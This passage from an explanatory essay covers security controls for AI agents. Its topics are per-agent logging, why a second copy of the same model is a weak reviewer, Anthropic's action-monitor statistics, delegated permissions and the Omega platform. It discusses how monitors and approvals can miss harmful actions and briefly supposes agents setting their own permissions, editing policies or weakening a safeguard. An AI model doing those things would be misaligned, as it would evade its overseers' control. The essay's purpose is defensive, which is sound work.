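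Separate log storage works as before, as long as no agent administers the log server. But if thousands of agents share an engineer's account, the account name doesn't show which one acted. Each log entry should therefore identify the agent, its model version, its task and the person who assigned the task.

### Deterrence and second opinions

Banerjee and Aarne count criminal penalties as some deterrent to human insiders, but courts cannot imprison an AI agent. The company can retrain the agent or switch it off, but it would be unwise to rely on that prospect to deter it. Penalties can still apply to the person who started the agent, which gives that person a reason to choose its permissions carefully. But they may not foresee how the agent will use those permissions, so security has to depend more on technical limits.

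Having a second copy of the same model approve an agent's requests is a weak form of multi-party approval, because both copies can fail for the same reason. They have the same training, so a misleading error message that fools one may also fool the other.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic estimated from past incidents on its claude.ai website that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. Those bugs had got past the existing checks, so the reviewer would be a useful addition, but it would still have missed about two thirds. Adding a second copy would reduce the share missed to about 44% (⅔ × ⅔) if the two made independent mistakes, but leave it at 67% if they missed exactly the same bugs. The estimate doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, and it concerns bugs, not deliberate attempts to weaken a safeguard.

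A model from another developer would probably share fewer weaknesses with the agent. For simple rules, such as the bounds on a threshold, ordinary software is better still, because it applies the rule however the request is worded.

### A billion decisions a month

Anthropic says a monitor checks every action by the agents on its platform, usually within seconds, before the action takes effect. In August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person.

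People couldn't replace the monitor. At ten seconds each, a billion decisions would take 2.8 million hours, or a month of full-time work for about 17,000 people. Infobae reports that Anthropic has 5,300 employees. About 11 people working full-time could review every blocked action at five minutes each, but the monitor has already stopped those actions.

The harmful actions that the monitor lets through are more worrying, and the low blocking rate doesn't show how many there are. Random checks would rarely find them. If one permitted decision in a million were harmful, a person who checked 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of finding one. Narrow permissions help because they don't depend on anyone noticing the harmful action.

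Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own workforce found that by August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. A Russian summary, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), explains that these hours measure computing and tool use, not useful work, and that in some teams, reading everything the agents produced could take more than half the working week. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes one engineer describing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

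Human approval also delays the agents. They spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Without any waiting, they could do up to five times as much work, which gives companies a strong reason to drop approvals. Dropping approvals alone would gain less than that, because agents also wait for instructions and feedback. A company can avoid much of the wait for approval and still keep the most important checks by requiring approval for only a few calls, as in the cluster example.

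### Less power than the person it serves

An agent that uses an engineer's login can do everything the engineer can, even if its task is only to restart one server. If the agent instead has a powerful account of its own, a junior employee could ask it to do things the employee isn't allowed to do.

Delegated permissions avoid both problems. The agent gets only the powers that appear on three lists: what the person may do, what this type of agent may do, and what the task needs. In set notation,

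agent's powers = person ∩ agent type ∩ task.

Suppose an engineer asks a maintenance agent to repair server 17.

| Power | Engineer has it | Agent type may have it | Task needs it | Agent gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart server 17 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restart server 18 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Read the weights on server 17 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Order a replacement part | No | Yes | Yes | No |

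The rule in the last row prevents the engineer from using the agent to spend money without authority. The same rule applies whenever the agent passes part of the job to another agent, so each handover can remove powers but never add any.

Somebody has to decide which permissions the agent needs for each task. If the agent decides this itself, the permissions no longer restrict it. A company could instead set standard permissions for each kind of repair ticket. If these are too narrow, the agent will keep asking for more, and busy employees may start approving its requests without reading them.

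### Omega, a platform for restricted agents

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that enforces an agent's permissions from outside the agent. Omega runs in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor, with an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode, so it also aims to keep out the cloud provider.

AMD's processors can divide the memory of a confidential virtual machine between several privilege levels. Omega uses three, with a small monitor at the highest level and the agents and the language model at the lowest. The orchestrator, which starts the agents and enforces their policies, runs at the level between them. The processor prevents an agent from writing to the memory of the levels above, even if the agent takes over the whole program it runs in. Agents can send requests to the model but can't access its weights.

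A task goes through five steps:

1. The agent's provider registers its software along with a policy on what it may do.
2. A user submits a task, with a policy for that task.
3. The orchestrator checks that the agent's components match their expected measurements, then starts the agent.
4. Whenever the agent tries to use a tool or contact another agent, the orchestrator checks the policy before letting the request through.
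5. The orchestrator records each action in a tamper-evident log, which the user receives with the result.

Bodea and colleagues found that giving every agent its own confidential virtual machine, though simpler, was too slow. Each machine took about 18 seconds to start, and an AMD server can run only about 500 at once. They simulated 10,000 agents handling a million prompts over 12 hours. With separate machines, half the tasks waited at least 1.8 seconds to start, and 1% waited at least 38 seconds, about 22 times as long as the slowest 1% waited with containers, a lighter way of separating programs.

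Omega avoids most of this delay by running many agents in one machine. It also measures the shared platform once and reuses the result, so each new attestation report only has to cover the parts that differ between agents. Bodea and colleagues, who designed Omega, report that it matched the speed of a system without confidential computing and cut the delay in messages between agents more than tenfold compared with separate machines. They also report that, in a benchmark of attacks on agents' tools, Omega's policies stopped a range of attacks while still letting the agents do their work.

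Omega depends on AMD's hardware protections, which Fabricked and similar attacks have broken, and it doesn't try to stop physical attacks. Its agents also share one orchestrator, so a flaw there could expose all of them. Omega can't correct a bad policy either. If the policy lets a maintenance agent raise the filter threshold to 1, the orchestrator will allow the change and log it accurately. An AI developer using such a system for its own agents would therefore need to have people approve the policies and keep the agents from editing them.
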